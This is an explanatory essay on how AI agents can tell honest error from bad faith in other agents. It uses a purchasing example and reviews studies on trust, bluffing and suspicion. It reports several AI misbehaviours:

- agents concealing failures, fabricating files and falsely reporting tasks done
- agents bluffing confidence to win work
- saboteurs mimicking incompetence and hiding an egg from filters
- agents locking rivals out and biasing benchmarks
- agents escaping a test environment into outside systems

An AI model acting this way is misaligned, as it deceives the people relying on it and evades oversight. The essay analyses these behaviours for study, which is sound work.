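| Who gains | Errors favour different sellers about equally | Errors favour whoever rewards the supplier | Someone else planted the false prices |
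| Size of the stakes | Errors are as common on small orders as on large ones | Errors cluster on large orders | Large orders involve complicated discount tables |
| Chance of a check | Errors are as common whether or not a check is likely | Errors cluster where a check is unlikely | The supplier works harder when it expects a check |
| Independent sources | The supplier's own source also had the wrong price | The supplier had the right price and reported another | The price changed in the meantime, or the supplier made a slip in copying |
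| Response to correction | The error stops | The error returns or moves elsewhere | The supplier keeps no memory between jobs |
| Concealment | The supplier shows its sources and doubts | The supplier hides them | The supplier's developer never documented them |

Almost any wrong price benefits somebody, so who gains from an error means most when the purchasing agent already had a reason to suspect a link to Seller A. Three honest errors have a 12.5% chance of all favouring Seller A, but a 25% chance of all favouring the same seller, whichever it is. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence if the agent chose its suspect only after noticing it. Even a real pattern may implicate the wrong party, such as the relay that keeps reading a planted price.

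**Size of the stakes.** Saboteurs have good reason to behave well until more is at stake. *The Trust-based Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Seymour, 2009) calls agents that do this "sneaky" and compares them to an eBay seller who earns good ratings, takes payment for several expensive items and vanishes. In Seymour's simulation, agents that kept updating their estimates of one another's trustworthiness earned 3.8 times as much on average as agents using a simpler trust model.

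Suppose a supplier makes four errors in 100 orders, all of them among the ten largest. The odds against this happening by chance are almost 19,000 to 1. But incompetence could also explain the pattern if only large orders involve discount tables and the supplier reads those tables badly. The purchasing agent can distinguish this from manipulation by asking for large orders from sellers with no discounts, and for small orders from sellers with complicated price lists.

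A supplier that suddenly starts failing after a long good record may look like Seymour's eBay seller, but its software may simply have changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the public registry of servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had silently changed what they advertised, for example by rewriting a description while keeping the same name. But 4.2% had moved their connection to a different host, so the good record might belong to somebody else's machine.

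If a supplier makes fewer errors when it expects a check, that is unusually strong evidence of manipulation, because a stale page or a misread table has no connection with the purchasing agent's plans to check. To test for this, the agent could choose half of the supplier's quotes at random, tell the supplier that it will verify those, and secretly verify them all. Random choice avoids a bias toward easier quotes in the announced half. If errors are much rarer in that half, the supplier is responding to the announcement, either by working harder or by lying less.

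A supplier with equal error rates could still be dishonest. In the customer-service study, models lied about equally often to trusting and distrustful customers. When dealing with the 11 models that lied most readily, distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies they were told, and trusting customers caught 32%. The researchers never told the models how trusting a customer was, so the models may have had too little information to adjust their behaviour.

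A second source can show that a supplier's price is wrong, but judging the motive requires evidence of what the supplier knew. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in agents, gives the example of an agent that reports a successful download after a tool result showed that the file does not exist. The paper's definition of deception requires a goal and a mismatch between what the agent says or does and either the information it had or the facts. Only a mismatch with the agent's own information is evidence against an honest mistake, because every honest mistake conflicts with the facts.

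The purchasing agent can create this kind of evidence by asking Seller B for a price list before mentioning an order, much as the customer-service study began with a neutral question. If Seller B lists a price of $110 and later quotes $130, ignorance is a poor explanation for the difference.

An agent's response to a specific correction reveals more than its response to a complaint. If the purchasing agent points out that $130 is the price with armrests, an honest supplier should get that page right from then on, and its accuracy elsewhere should stay the same. A saboteur might fix that page and start inflating prices on another. An admission of guilt is weak evidence, because accused models sometimes confess to things they did not do.

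How strongly concealment suggests manipulation depends on what is hidden and how often honest suppliers hide it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 11 models when something prevented them from finishing a task. The agents typically concealed the failure, for example by guessing a result, switching to another source or fabricating a file. A supplier that does this is misleading the purchasing agent about its work, but that is not evidence that it is working for Seller A.

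Leaving a capability undocumented is weak evidence of bad faith. Liu and colleagues found undocumented capabilities in all of the most sophisticated malicious skills, but in none of the simplest. Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of the listings that declared any tools understated what their contents could do. If honest suppliers understate at about that rate, hostile suppliers are at most 1.7 times as likely to do so (1/0.59), even if all of them do. An instruction to hide an action from the user, like the one in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper, is much stronger evidence because honest developers rarely need one.

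A single innocent cause can produce several of these patterns. A price that an attacker plants on a page always favours the attacker, and it can return after a correction if the supplier reads the page again. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for those two patterns would repeat the mistake of counting one bug three times.

### Can a saboteur hide behind incompetence?

Hanlon's razor gives bad actors a reason to look foolish. Ballantyne and Ditto state this as a cynical maxim: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." A saboteur that knew which patterns the purchasing agent looked for could spread its errors evenly, accept corrections and apologise. If it behaved exactly like an honest but incompetent supplier, every likelihood ratio would be 1, and no amount of evidence would expose it.

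A saboteur that makes the same errors on the same orders as the supplier it imitates is arguably no worse than that supplier, because the firm loses the same amount. To do more damage, the saboteur must behave differently, which gives the firm something to detect.

This argument holds only if the imitation is perfect in every respect that affects the firm, and the purchasing agent can check only the respects it observes. If the agent monitors only the error rate, a saboteur can match an honest supplier's 1% but save its one error in 100 orders for the 200-chair order, which costs the firm $2,000 a year instead of about $40.

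An agent's past imitation of an honest one also doesn't limit the damage it can do later. Seymour's eBay seller looks just like an honest one until the last few sales. A limit on wrong prices also doesn't cover other kinds of harm. For example, a supplier could quote prices exactly as an honest one would while selling the firm's purchasing plans to Seller A.

Saboteurs that coordinate their errors can do more damage than their individual records suggest. Three such reviewers can swing far more majority votes than three that err independently, although each reviewer's record looks the same. The purchasing agent would have to compare the reviewers' errors to notice the coordination, but honest reviewers that share a model might also err together.

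Finally, the limit may be uncomfortably high. A saboteur can do the most damage without standing out by imitating the worst honest supplier that the firm would keep. If the firm tolerates random errors in 10% of orders, the saboteur can cost it about $398 a year, compared with $40 if the firm tolerates 1%. The firm can reduce this loss without judging anyone's motives by demanding better work from every supplier. Monitoring where errors fall, as well as how many there are, prevents the more expensive kinds of sabotage.

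### Comparing messages with actions

One way to detect uncooperative agents is to compare what they report with what they do. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) tried this before language-model agents were common, in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. Their method uses theory of mind, which means reasoning about what another party believes or wants. Each agent considers what it would do in a teammate's position, and whether the teammate's behaviour fits its message.

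The agents worked in a simulated grid, where the team's task was to visit as many squares as possible. Each agent told the others what it observed. Piazza and Behzadan first trained a cooperative team, then a self-interested agent that learned to send the team misleading messages. In the final test, three cooperative agents shared the grid with one self-interested agent.

The check has three steps:

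1. An agent takes the situation that a teammate reported and works out the best action in it, using its own estimate of how valuable each action is.
2. It compares this with the action it saw the teammate take. If the difference in value is below a set threshold, it counts the action as consistent with the message.
3. It raises its trust after a consistent action and lowers it after an inconsistent one, by an amount that depends on how many actions of that kind it has seen so far.

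With the theory-of-mind method, the team covered about as much of the grid as it did with a filter trained to recognise normal messages. Piazza and Behzadan then let the cooperative agents adapt their messages to the self-interested agent's presence. The filter no longer recognised the team's honest messages, so it stopped working well, but the theory-of-mind method was unaffected.

The main weakness of Piazza and Behzadan's method was that it distrusted cooperative agents more often than it trusted the self-interested one. They describe it as prone to distrust by design. Some of the imbalance may be due to the set-up, which had three cooperative agents and only one self-interested agent. The update rule is also severe. Trust starts at 1, and with the step size they chose, one inconsistent action in the first three steps would reduce it to zero.

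The method has a more basic problem as a way to tell error from bad faith, because it treats any departure from good play as uncooperative. It assumes that honest teammates share the observer's skills, or that the observer has access to theirs, so a clumsy but honest teammate would fail the check just as a saboteur would. A purchasing agent that used this method on a supplier with a weaker model would often mistake lack of ability for hostility.

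*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to look for signs of malicious intent in a series of interactions, without any information about the task. This removes the need for shared skills, but according to the paper, language models have systematic biases that can lead them to misjudge intent. An observer that knows nothing about the task may also struggle to tell a suspicious failure from one caused by a hard task.

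### When a bluff looks like bad luck

Some misleading claims are hard to detect because honest agents sometimes fail too. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses agents that overstate their confidence to win work. In the paper's model, a user has two tasks, one after the other. For each, an agent says whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, and the user either pays it to do the task or does the task herself. She prefers to hire the agent only if its chance of success is above 60%.

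The agent may be honest or strategic, and able or less able. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able agent finds only 20% easy, where an easy task is one the agent has an 85% chance of completing. The user must learn about both honesty and ability, and one message can move the two estimates in opposite directions. For example, an agent that admits to a 15% chance of success seems more honest but less able. If the user doesn't hire the agent, she doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

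Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. When an agent claims an 85% chance of success and fails, she blames bad luck, because honest agents fail 15% of the time on easy tasks. A strategic agent with a hard task therefore gains by claiming 85%, because it collects the fee and loses no reputation for honesty if it fails.

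If the user instead expects strategic agents to bluff, a failure is evidence of dishonesty, but often weak evidence. An able agent that always claims 85% fails on 29% of tasks, while an honest agent's confident claims fail 15% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.29/0.15 = 1.9. For a less able agent that always claims 85%, the failure rate is 71% and the ratio is 4.7. A failed claim is stronger evidence of dishonesty when the agent is known to be weak, because a weak agent that always sounds confident must be bluffing on most of its tasks.

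Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the agent in almost 4,000 trials. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. It claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks and on 98% of the easy ones. At those rates, an able agent's failure after a confident claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. About five such failures would provide as much evidence as one suspicious price in the chair example.

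The 56% figure comes from a model that was told it was strategic and should maximise its payoff, so it does not estimate how often AI agents bluff in ordinary use. The model also bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed in 72% of the cases where a strategic agent should always bluff, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the model real maths questions without telling it its chance of success. They asked each question once normally and once as part of the game. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. In the game, its confidence also became less informative, as the difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

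An agent can directly test whether an incentive changes another agent's answer by asking the same question with and without the incentive. For example, a purchasing agent could request some quotes as routine price research and others as part of a large order, provided that the supplier could not tell which requests were tests.

Knowing that a supplier bluffs does not undo most of the harm. Using the rates from the game with known chances of success, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed every claim would lose 68% of what she could have gained from hiring an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because its claims still would not show her which tasks were easy. She would have to get that information elsewhere, as the purchasing agent does when it opens Seller B's page and reads the price itself.

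## Are current AI agents too trusting of one another?

A purchasing agent can weigh the evidence for bad faith only if it considers that its supplier might be misleading it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models often relied on a bad source that they could have recognized as bad, and sometimes followed advice that they themselves rated as harmful. But making agents more suspicious has drawbacks. And a model that fails to notice that a source is unreliable may still be right to doubt that the source is malicious.

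### How people guard against being misled

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms to guard against being misinformed by others, whether by accident or on purpose. They call this *epistemic vigilance* and describe it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to how pedestrians walk through a crowd. Pedestrians pass close to strangers without hesitation, but they watch where others are going and pay more attention when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive.

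People can be vigilant about the content of a claim or about its source. Sperber and colleagues hold that a reliable source must be both competent and benevolent, which closely matches the distinction between ability and willingness. They consider benevolence the greater problem because other people are mistaken about as often as we are, but their interests are rarely exactly the same as ours.

Even trained people find it hard to detect a lie from the speaker's behaviour, so the human standard is not high in every respect. People are better at adjusting their trust to the topic and the circumstances. For instance, they might believe a friend about Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

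Judging a source and recognising a lie also seem to be separate skills. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred the word of a kind person to that of a malicious one. At around four, children began to recognise a lie from the speaker's stated intention to deceive, and they got better at this over the next two years. An AI agent could likewise have one skill without the other, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

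### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude models notice an unreliable peer. In each run, a listener agent made 10 to 15 scored decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. All its information came from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of one route, and these parts overlapped. Three scouts told the truth, while the fourth lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

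The overlap made it possible to find the liar. If one scout says a road is clear and another says it is blocked, the listener knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also says it is clear, the second is probably the liar.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies:

- "trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict one another;
- "learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it.

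The models chose routes less accurately as the liar lied more often. Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Guessing between the two routes would score 0.5, so the Sonnet models got little benefit from the three honest scouts when the liar lied often. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knew who was lying, and this order held across four scenarios.

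The experiment tests whether a listener can detect unreliability, but barely tests whether it can judge motive. A scout with a faulty speed sensor could have sent the same false reports, and "learn who lies" would have dropped it just as quickly. Detecting unreliability is enough for choosing a route, because the listener only needs to know which reports to ignore.

The motive would matter if the listener could repair the sensor, or if the liar could respond to suspicion by lying only about roads that no other scout had seen. This liar was scripted, so it could not respond. The false reports concerned things that affected the decisions, which was one possible clue to motive, but the listener earned no extra credit for noticing it.

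The test was also easier than a purchasing agent's task because the other scouts never made mistakes, so every contradiction involved a lie. An honest supplier that gets 10% of prices wrong has a 65% chance of making at least one error in ten quotes. A purchasing agent that dropped suppliers as readily as "learn who lies" does would soon lose most of its honest suppliers.

### Following advice that a model rates as harmful

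Agents can follow advice even when they recognise that it is bad, which is a separate problem from failing to notice a liar. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from six companies on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the best offer from listings that included a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw.

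A second model, GPT-5, advised the agent at every step. The researchers gave GPT-5 the right answer and told it either to help or to mislead the agent. They told the agent only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

Without advice, the agents succeeded on about 71% of tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. The effect of malicious advice varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.8's success rate falling by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. There were four website tasks and ten of every other kind, so the results for individual models are rough. Agents that succeeded more often without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

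Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely counterproductive) to 1 (the best possible step). The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. They conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser naively. This is probably right in general, but an average rating doesn't show that an agent recognised every bad suggestion it followed. The agents may also have evaluated the advice only because they were asked to rate it.

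The same gap appears when models read documents. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports more than a million trials with six models, which reliably detected fabricated statistics shown in isolation. When the models had to combine several sources, they treated the same kind of statistics as valid, even when their written reasoning had flagged the fabrication. Anthropic similarly concluded that its own models understood in the abstract that sources have incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but were not disposed to act on this without prompting.

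Models may trust other agents more than they trust users. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that all 18 models they tested carried out a harmful request when it came from a peer agent. Some of these models had resisted the same request when it came directly or through a document.

The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because 17 of the 18 models also complied when the request came directly, and 15 did when it came through a document. Only one model therefore did for a peer what it refused to do for a user, and only three did for a peer what they didn't do when the request was in a document. The study is much better evidence that models in mid-2025 were easy to misuse in general.

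In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation broke out of their test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm outside systems, but another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran the code, although nobody with the authority to approve this had done so.

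In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report related failures from a test in which 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents that had access to email, chat and files. Some agents obeyed people other than their owners, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases don't show how common such failures are.

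### Why more suspicion is no cure

An obvious remedy is to warn agents about their advisers. Robinson and colleagues told each agent that a recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and that it should follow the recommendation only if it seemed correct. In a more elaborate safeguard, they used separate queries to have the model rate the suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments and choose an action without any advice. They then used a formula to determine whether to follow the adviser.

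The average changes they report imply these success rates, compared with 71% for an agent with no adviser:

| Safeguard | With malicious advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate rating and choice | 67% | 74% |

Both safeguards removed most of the benefit of good advice. The second protected agents much better against bad advice, but its results in both columns are close to 71%, which suggests it worked largely by making agents ignore their advisers.

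The formula also does not distinguish incompetence from malice. If v is the rating of a suggested action, the formula sets the likelihood of that suggestion at (1 + v)/2 for a benevolent adviser and (1 − v)/2 for a malicious one. A suggestion rated −0.47 is therefore treated as 2.8 times as likely under malice as under benevolence, even if the adviser just made a mistake.

Suspicion can also make it harder for a group to use what its members know. In a *hidden-profile* task, the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and facts known only to individual members favour the right one. For example, four agents might all know that Seller A's chairs are cheaper, but only one knows that they fail local fire regulations.

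Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options and then voted. The decisions included hiring, investment and buying property. Over 400 runs per model, the right option won a majority in about 85% of runs with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. If all four agents had voted by coin toss, at least three would have picked the right option in about 31% of runs. Most groups therefore got little or no benefit from talking.

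An agent with a decisive private fact can look much like the lying scout, because both make claims that nobody else can confirm and that contradict what the others believe. A listener that discounted every such claim would be safer among the scouts but would miss the fire regulations. Anthropic therefore argues that "turning a simple dial" from trust towards scepticism would fix one problem and worsen the other.

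That argument is sound, but the hidden-profile result may have less to do with trust than the argument suggests. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

In one task, four agents had to choose where to take refuge. They all knew that West City had a bridge and well-supplied hotels, and that a mudslide had blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knew that the river was just below the bridge, and only one other knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. Neither fact ruled out West City without the other, so each agent had a reason to think its own wasn't worth mentioning. The other two agents held facts that similarly counted against East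 Town, the third option, so North Hill was the right answer.

Li and colleagues tested whether the groups failed to share facts or failed to use them by making every agent state everything it knew at the start. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since the agents used the facts once they heard them, the groups had failed mainly because agents didn't volunteer facts or ask one another for more, and greater suspicion would not fix that.

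Encouraging disagreement had mixed results. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to be confrontational, no group reached a majority for the right answer. Adding one dissenting agent to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

People have this problem too. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, while people who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4% of the time. The gap was 22 percentage points, compared with 50 for GPT-4.1 on the same tasks.

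### Do models consider motives?

A listener can drop an unreliable scout without asking why it was wrong, but a purchasing agent may need to know whether a supplier has a reason to mislead it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this kind of reasoning directly. They compared models with a formula from cognitive science that describes what an adviser is trying to achieve:

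value to the adviser = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × adviser's own gain

Here λ is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete altruism. Suppose a supplier would earn a $1,000 commission by steering an order to Seller A, and that this would cost the firm $2,000. Steering the order is worthwhile for the supplier if 1,000 × (1 − λ) is more than 2,000 × λ, which holds when λ is below one third. A vigilant purchasing agent that knew about the commission would discount a recommendation of Seller A unless it had good reason to think the supplier's λ was higher than one third.

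The models read short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, with recommendations from 16 speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and what they stood to gain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other large models discounted biased advice much as people did, with correlations above 0.9. Three *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched people's judgments less closely.

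The larger models did far worse on 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. Their opinions of the products barely reflected their own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and of its reward for the advertisement. The correlation with the formula was below 0.2 for every model. Asking them in one sentence to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31.

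Some of the drop may be reasonable, because a real advertisement contains information the formula leaves out, such as signs that the presenter knows the subject. The models also did worse on long advertisements than on short ones, which suggests other details distracted them. All these models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Recognising a stated incentive is easier than suspecting an unstated motive. Wu and Shi (2026) examined the harder case in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, using a story in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models and people rated how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

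All ten models judged the doctor who reported the fraud more kindly than people did, rating him as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile. But when the doctor kept quiet, Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including the good ones.

The difference was larger when there was no list of motives to choose from. In a similar story, an insurance employee learns that colleagues have misled customers. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's explanations of the employee's behaviour with those of 201 people from an earlier study. People named a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on what the employee did, while Gemma named one in 0% to 1%.

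Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93% when an added sentence gave the employee a grudge against his colleagues, but was 0% to 7% when the added sentence was an irrelevant one about moving an armchair. Gemma could attribute malice readily, but rarely did so without a reason. Nobody tested people on the grudge version, so it is unclear whether the grudge made Gemma too suspicious.

Gemma may have given low hostility ratings because it represented the hostile motive internally without reporting it, or because it hardly represented the motive at all. To investigate, Wu and Shi used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to recognise each motive from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on short texts about everyday events that stated why someone had acted.

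They then took a probe reading at the point where Gemma was about to give its rating, and put both on the same scale. A score of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state an opposing motive. These are the scores for the doctor who reported the fraud to his clinic:

| Motive | Internal reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
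| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two bad motives, Gemma's ratings and the internal readings were both low, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The probe could detect hostility, since its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated outright that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague. So Gemma's ratings were apparently low because it had formed little suspicion, not because it was hiding one. For the two good motives, its ratings were well above the internal readings.

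If this is right, asking such a model to be more candid would not reveal doubts about a supplier, because the model would have none. It would first need a reason to doubt. But a probe can miss information that the model stores in another form, and the researchers could probe only one small model. The other nine models gave similarly charitable ratings, perhaps for different reasons.

Applying this result to a faulty agent has several problems. First, nobody knows the whistleblower's true motive, so the models might be too kind or people too cynical. Second, reporting fraud is widely seen as good, whereas a supplier that quotes $130 instead of $110 has done something wrong. A model that is charitable about the first may not be charitable about the second. A model might also judge another AI agent differently than it would a human doctor, and its judgement might change when its own task is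 at stake.

Agents may be right to hesitate before suggesting malice at first, since one wrong price is weak evidence of bad faith when few suppliers are hostile. The greater danger is that a purchasing agent would never count such errors, and so would not notice when there were enough of them to make bad faith likely. Models are also not charitable in every setting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with conflicting instructions quickly assumed that their peers were obstructing them on purpose.

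## Are current AI agents too quick to suspect?

The agents that followed bad advice had no obvious conflict with their advisers. By contrast, the three agents in Anthropic's experiment had conflicting instructions, and only one of them could reach its goal.

### Three agents and one codebase

In each run, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to translate a server program from Python, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. Each copy had its own machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. Anthropic then watched for four hours.

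Anthropic tested agents that shared a machine, where each agent found that someone kept replacing its work with code in the wrong language. The explanation was innocent, since the other agents were following their own instructions. But all the models tested soon assumed that the obstruction was deliberate and retaliated. They locked one another out of the machine, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised some of their own programs as harmless or as another agent's.

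An agent acts in bad faith when it locks a colleague out to stop it working, but not when it overwrites the colleague's code only to finish its own translation, because the colleague's loss is then a side effect. The first suspicions were therefore mistaken, but they soon became correct because the agents retaliated. An agent that judged its peers only by the later part of the log would see real sabotage and miss the misunderstanding that started it.

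Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

- by force, when one agent shut the others out;
- by passivity, when all but one gave up;
- by truce, when all three agreed on a resolution;
- not at all.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. The 98% figure reflects only how conflicts ended, not how quickly agents became suspicious or acted. Mythos 5 was not slow to do either, and in some of its runs, one agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done.

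In all the runs that escaped the conflict, the agents recognised that their peers had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they then wrote apologies in the shared files, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that it helped to consider what the other agents wanted and how they would react, and to be willing to stop and defer to a person when the situation was unclear. This is an interpretation of the logs. Repeating the runs with agents that are told one another's instructions from the start would show how much of the hostility came from missing information.

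A truce was not always a good result for the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best. In one of these runs, the agent working in the language Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their own users' instructions.

### A pattern in the white space

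Nobody in that experiment had set out to do harm, but Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which some agents could be saboteurs. Twelve agents had to build a computer game together in the AI Village, a public project in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect until the next day.

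On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-5 had technical problems and went quiet, which made the other agents wary of it. On the second, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the pattern "EGG" in the white space of one of its scripts. Every other agent went along with this, and the group voted out GPT-5, which apologised even though it was never a saboteur.

Some suspicion was reasonable. The roll of a six-sided die gave each agent a one in six chance of being a saboteur, and at least one saboteur would be present on 89% of days. But an agent that searches a long script for any pattern will probably find one, whether or not the author put it there. The likelihood ratio of such a discovery is close to 1, so it should have left the probability that GPT-5 was a saboteur near one in six. GPT-5's silence was also weak evidence, because technical trouble can silence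 honest agents as well as saboteurs.

The episode is an anecdote from one vote in one informal game, and nobody measured how often innocent agents lost such votes. The rules also encouraged accusations, since the agents knew that saboteurs were likely and a wrong vote removed a colleague for only a day. The agents' suspicion still didn't catch every real saboteur. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each got an egg into the game undetected, with Opus 4.6 drawing its egg as a shape that the other agents' text filters could not recognise.

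A study of another deception game may explain why nobody defended GPT-5. In Werewolf, hidden "wolves" try to pass as villagers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, collected 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. They put 40 open models in the position of a villager and asked them how much each message changed their view of the accuser and the accused, on a scale from −3 (towards villager) to 3 (towards wolf).

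A direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by an average of 0.98 points when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. It also lowered suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for wolves, so a wolf could make itself less suspected by accusing someone else.

Models that already trusted the accuser raised their suspicion of the target by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager or a wolf. Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to consider that a trusted accuser may be lying. But the models may simply have been consistent, since a model that has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no reason to treat its accusation differently. Accusations from wolves the models already distrusted still raised suspicion of the target slightly, by 0.14 points, which is better evidence of credulity. Models with at least 30 billion parameters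 resisted these accusations, but the study included no models above 120 billion.

### What a warning does to an honest team

The AI Village agents knew that saboteurs were likely. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested what happens when a team is told only that one is possible. Four agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess against a computer opponent. On each turn, they discussed four possible moves and voted. In some games, their instructions warned that one of them might be an imposter.

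The table shows the team's median advantage at the end of 20 games, measured in pawns.

| Team | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +1.98 | +0.47 |
| Three honest agents and an honest but weak player | +0.91 | +0.64 |
| Three honest agents and an imposter with basic tactics | −1.16 | +0.72 |
| Three honest agents and an imposter with refined tactics | −2.85 | +1.45 |

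The agents treated the possibility of an imposter as a certainty and began to accuse one another. When the team included a weak player, they blamed that player, mistaking a lack of ability for bad faith. Some agents even concluded that they must be the imposter.

Whether such a warning is worthwhile depends on how often an imposter is present. Going by these medians, the warning left an honest team about 1.5 pawns worse off and a team with an imposter 1.9 or 4.3 pawns better off, depending on the imposter's tactics. It would help on balance only if an imposter was present in more than about 45% of games when the gain is 1.9 pawns, or 26% when it is 4.3. By comparison, studies of agent skills found that between 0.16% and 3.3% were malicious.

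These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and few games. The harm to honest teams is also uncertain. The difference was statistically significant, but the test combined four measures, including how much the agents reasoned before voting, so it does not show by itself that they played worse.

### Trust measured by paid checks

Agents seem less prone to suspicion when they have only a partner's record to go on. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had teams of four play a series of survival games. To escape, a team needs a four-part password. Each agent knows one part and can see which agents vouch for the other parts, but not their answers. In each round an agent can do one of three things:

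- pass;
- pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
- submit a password.

A correct password frees all the survivors, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits, the game eliminates one agent at random.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a scripted partner whose reliability Chen controlled. An agent that doesn't pay to check a teammate's answer is relying on it, so Chen measured trust by how far the number of checks fell. Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

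| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Reduction | Share of checks aimed at the partner, no memory | Same share after one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% | 24% | 25% |
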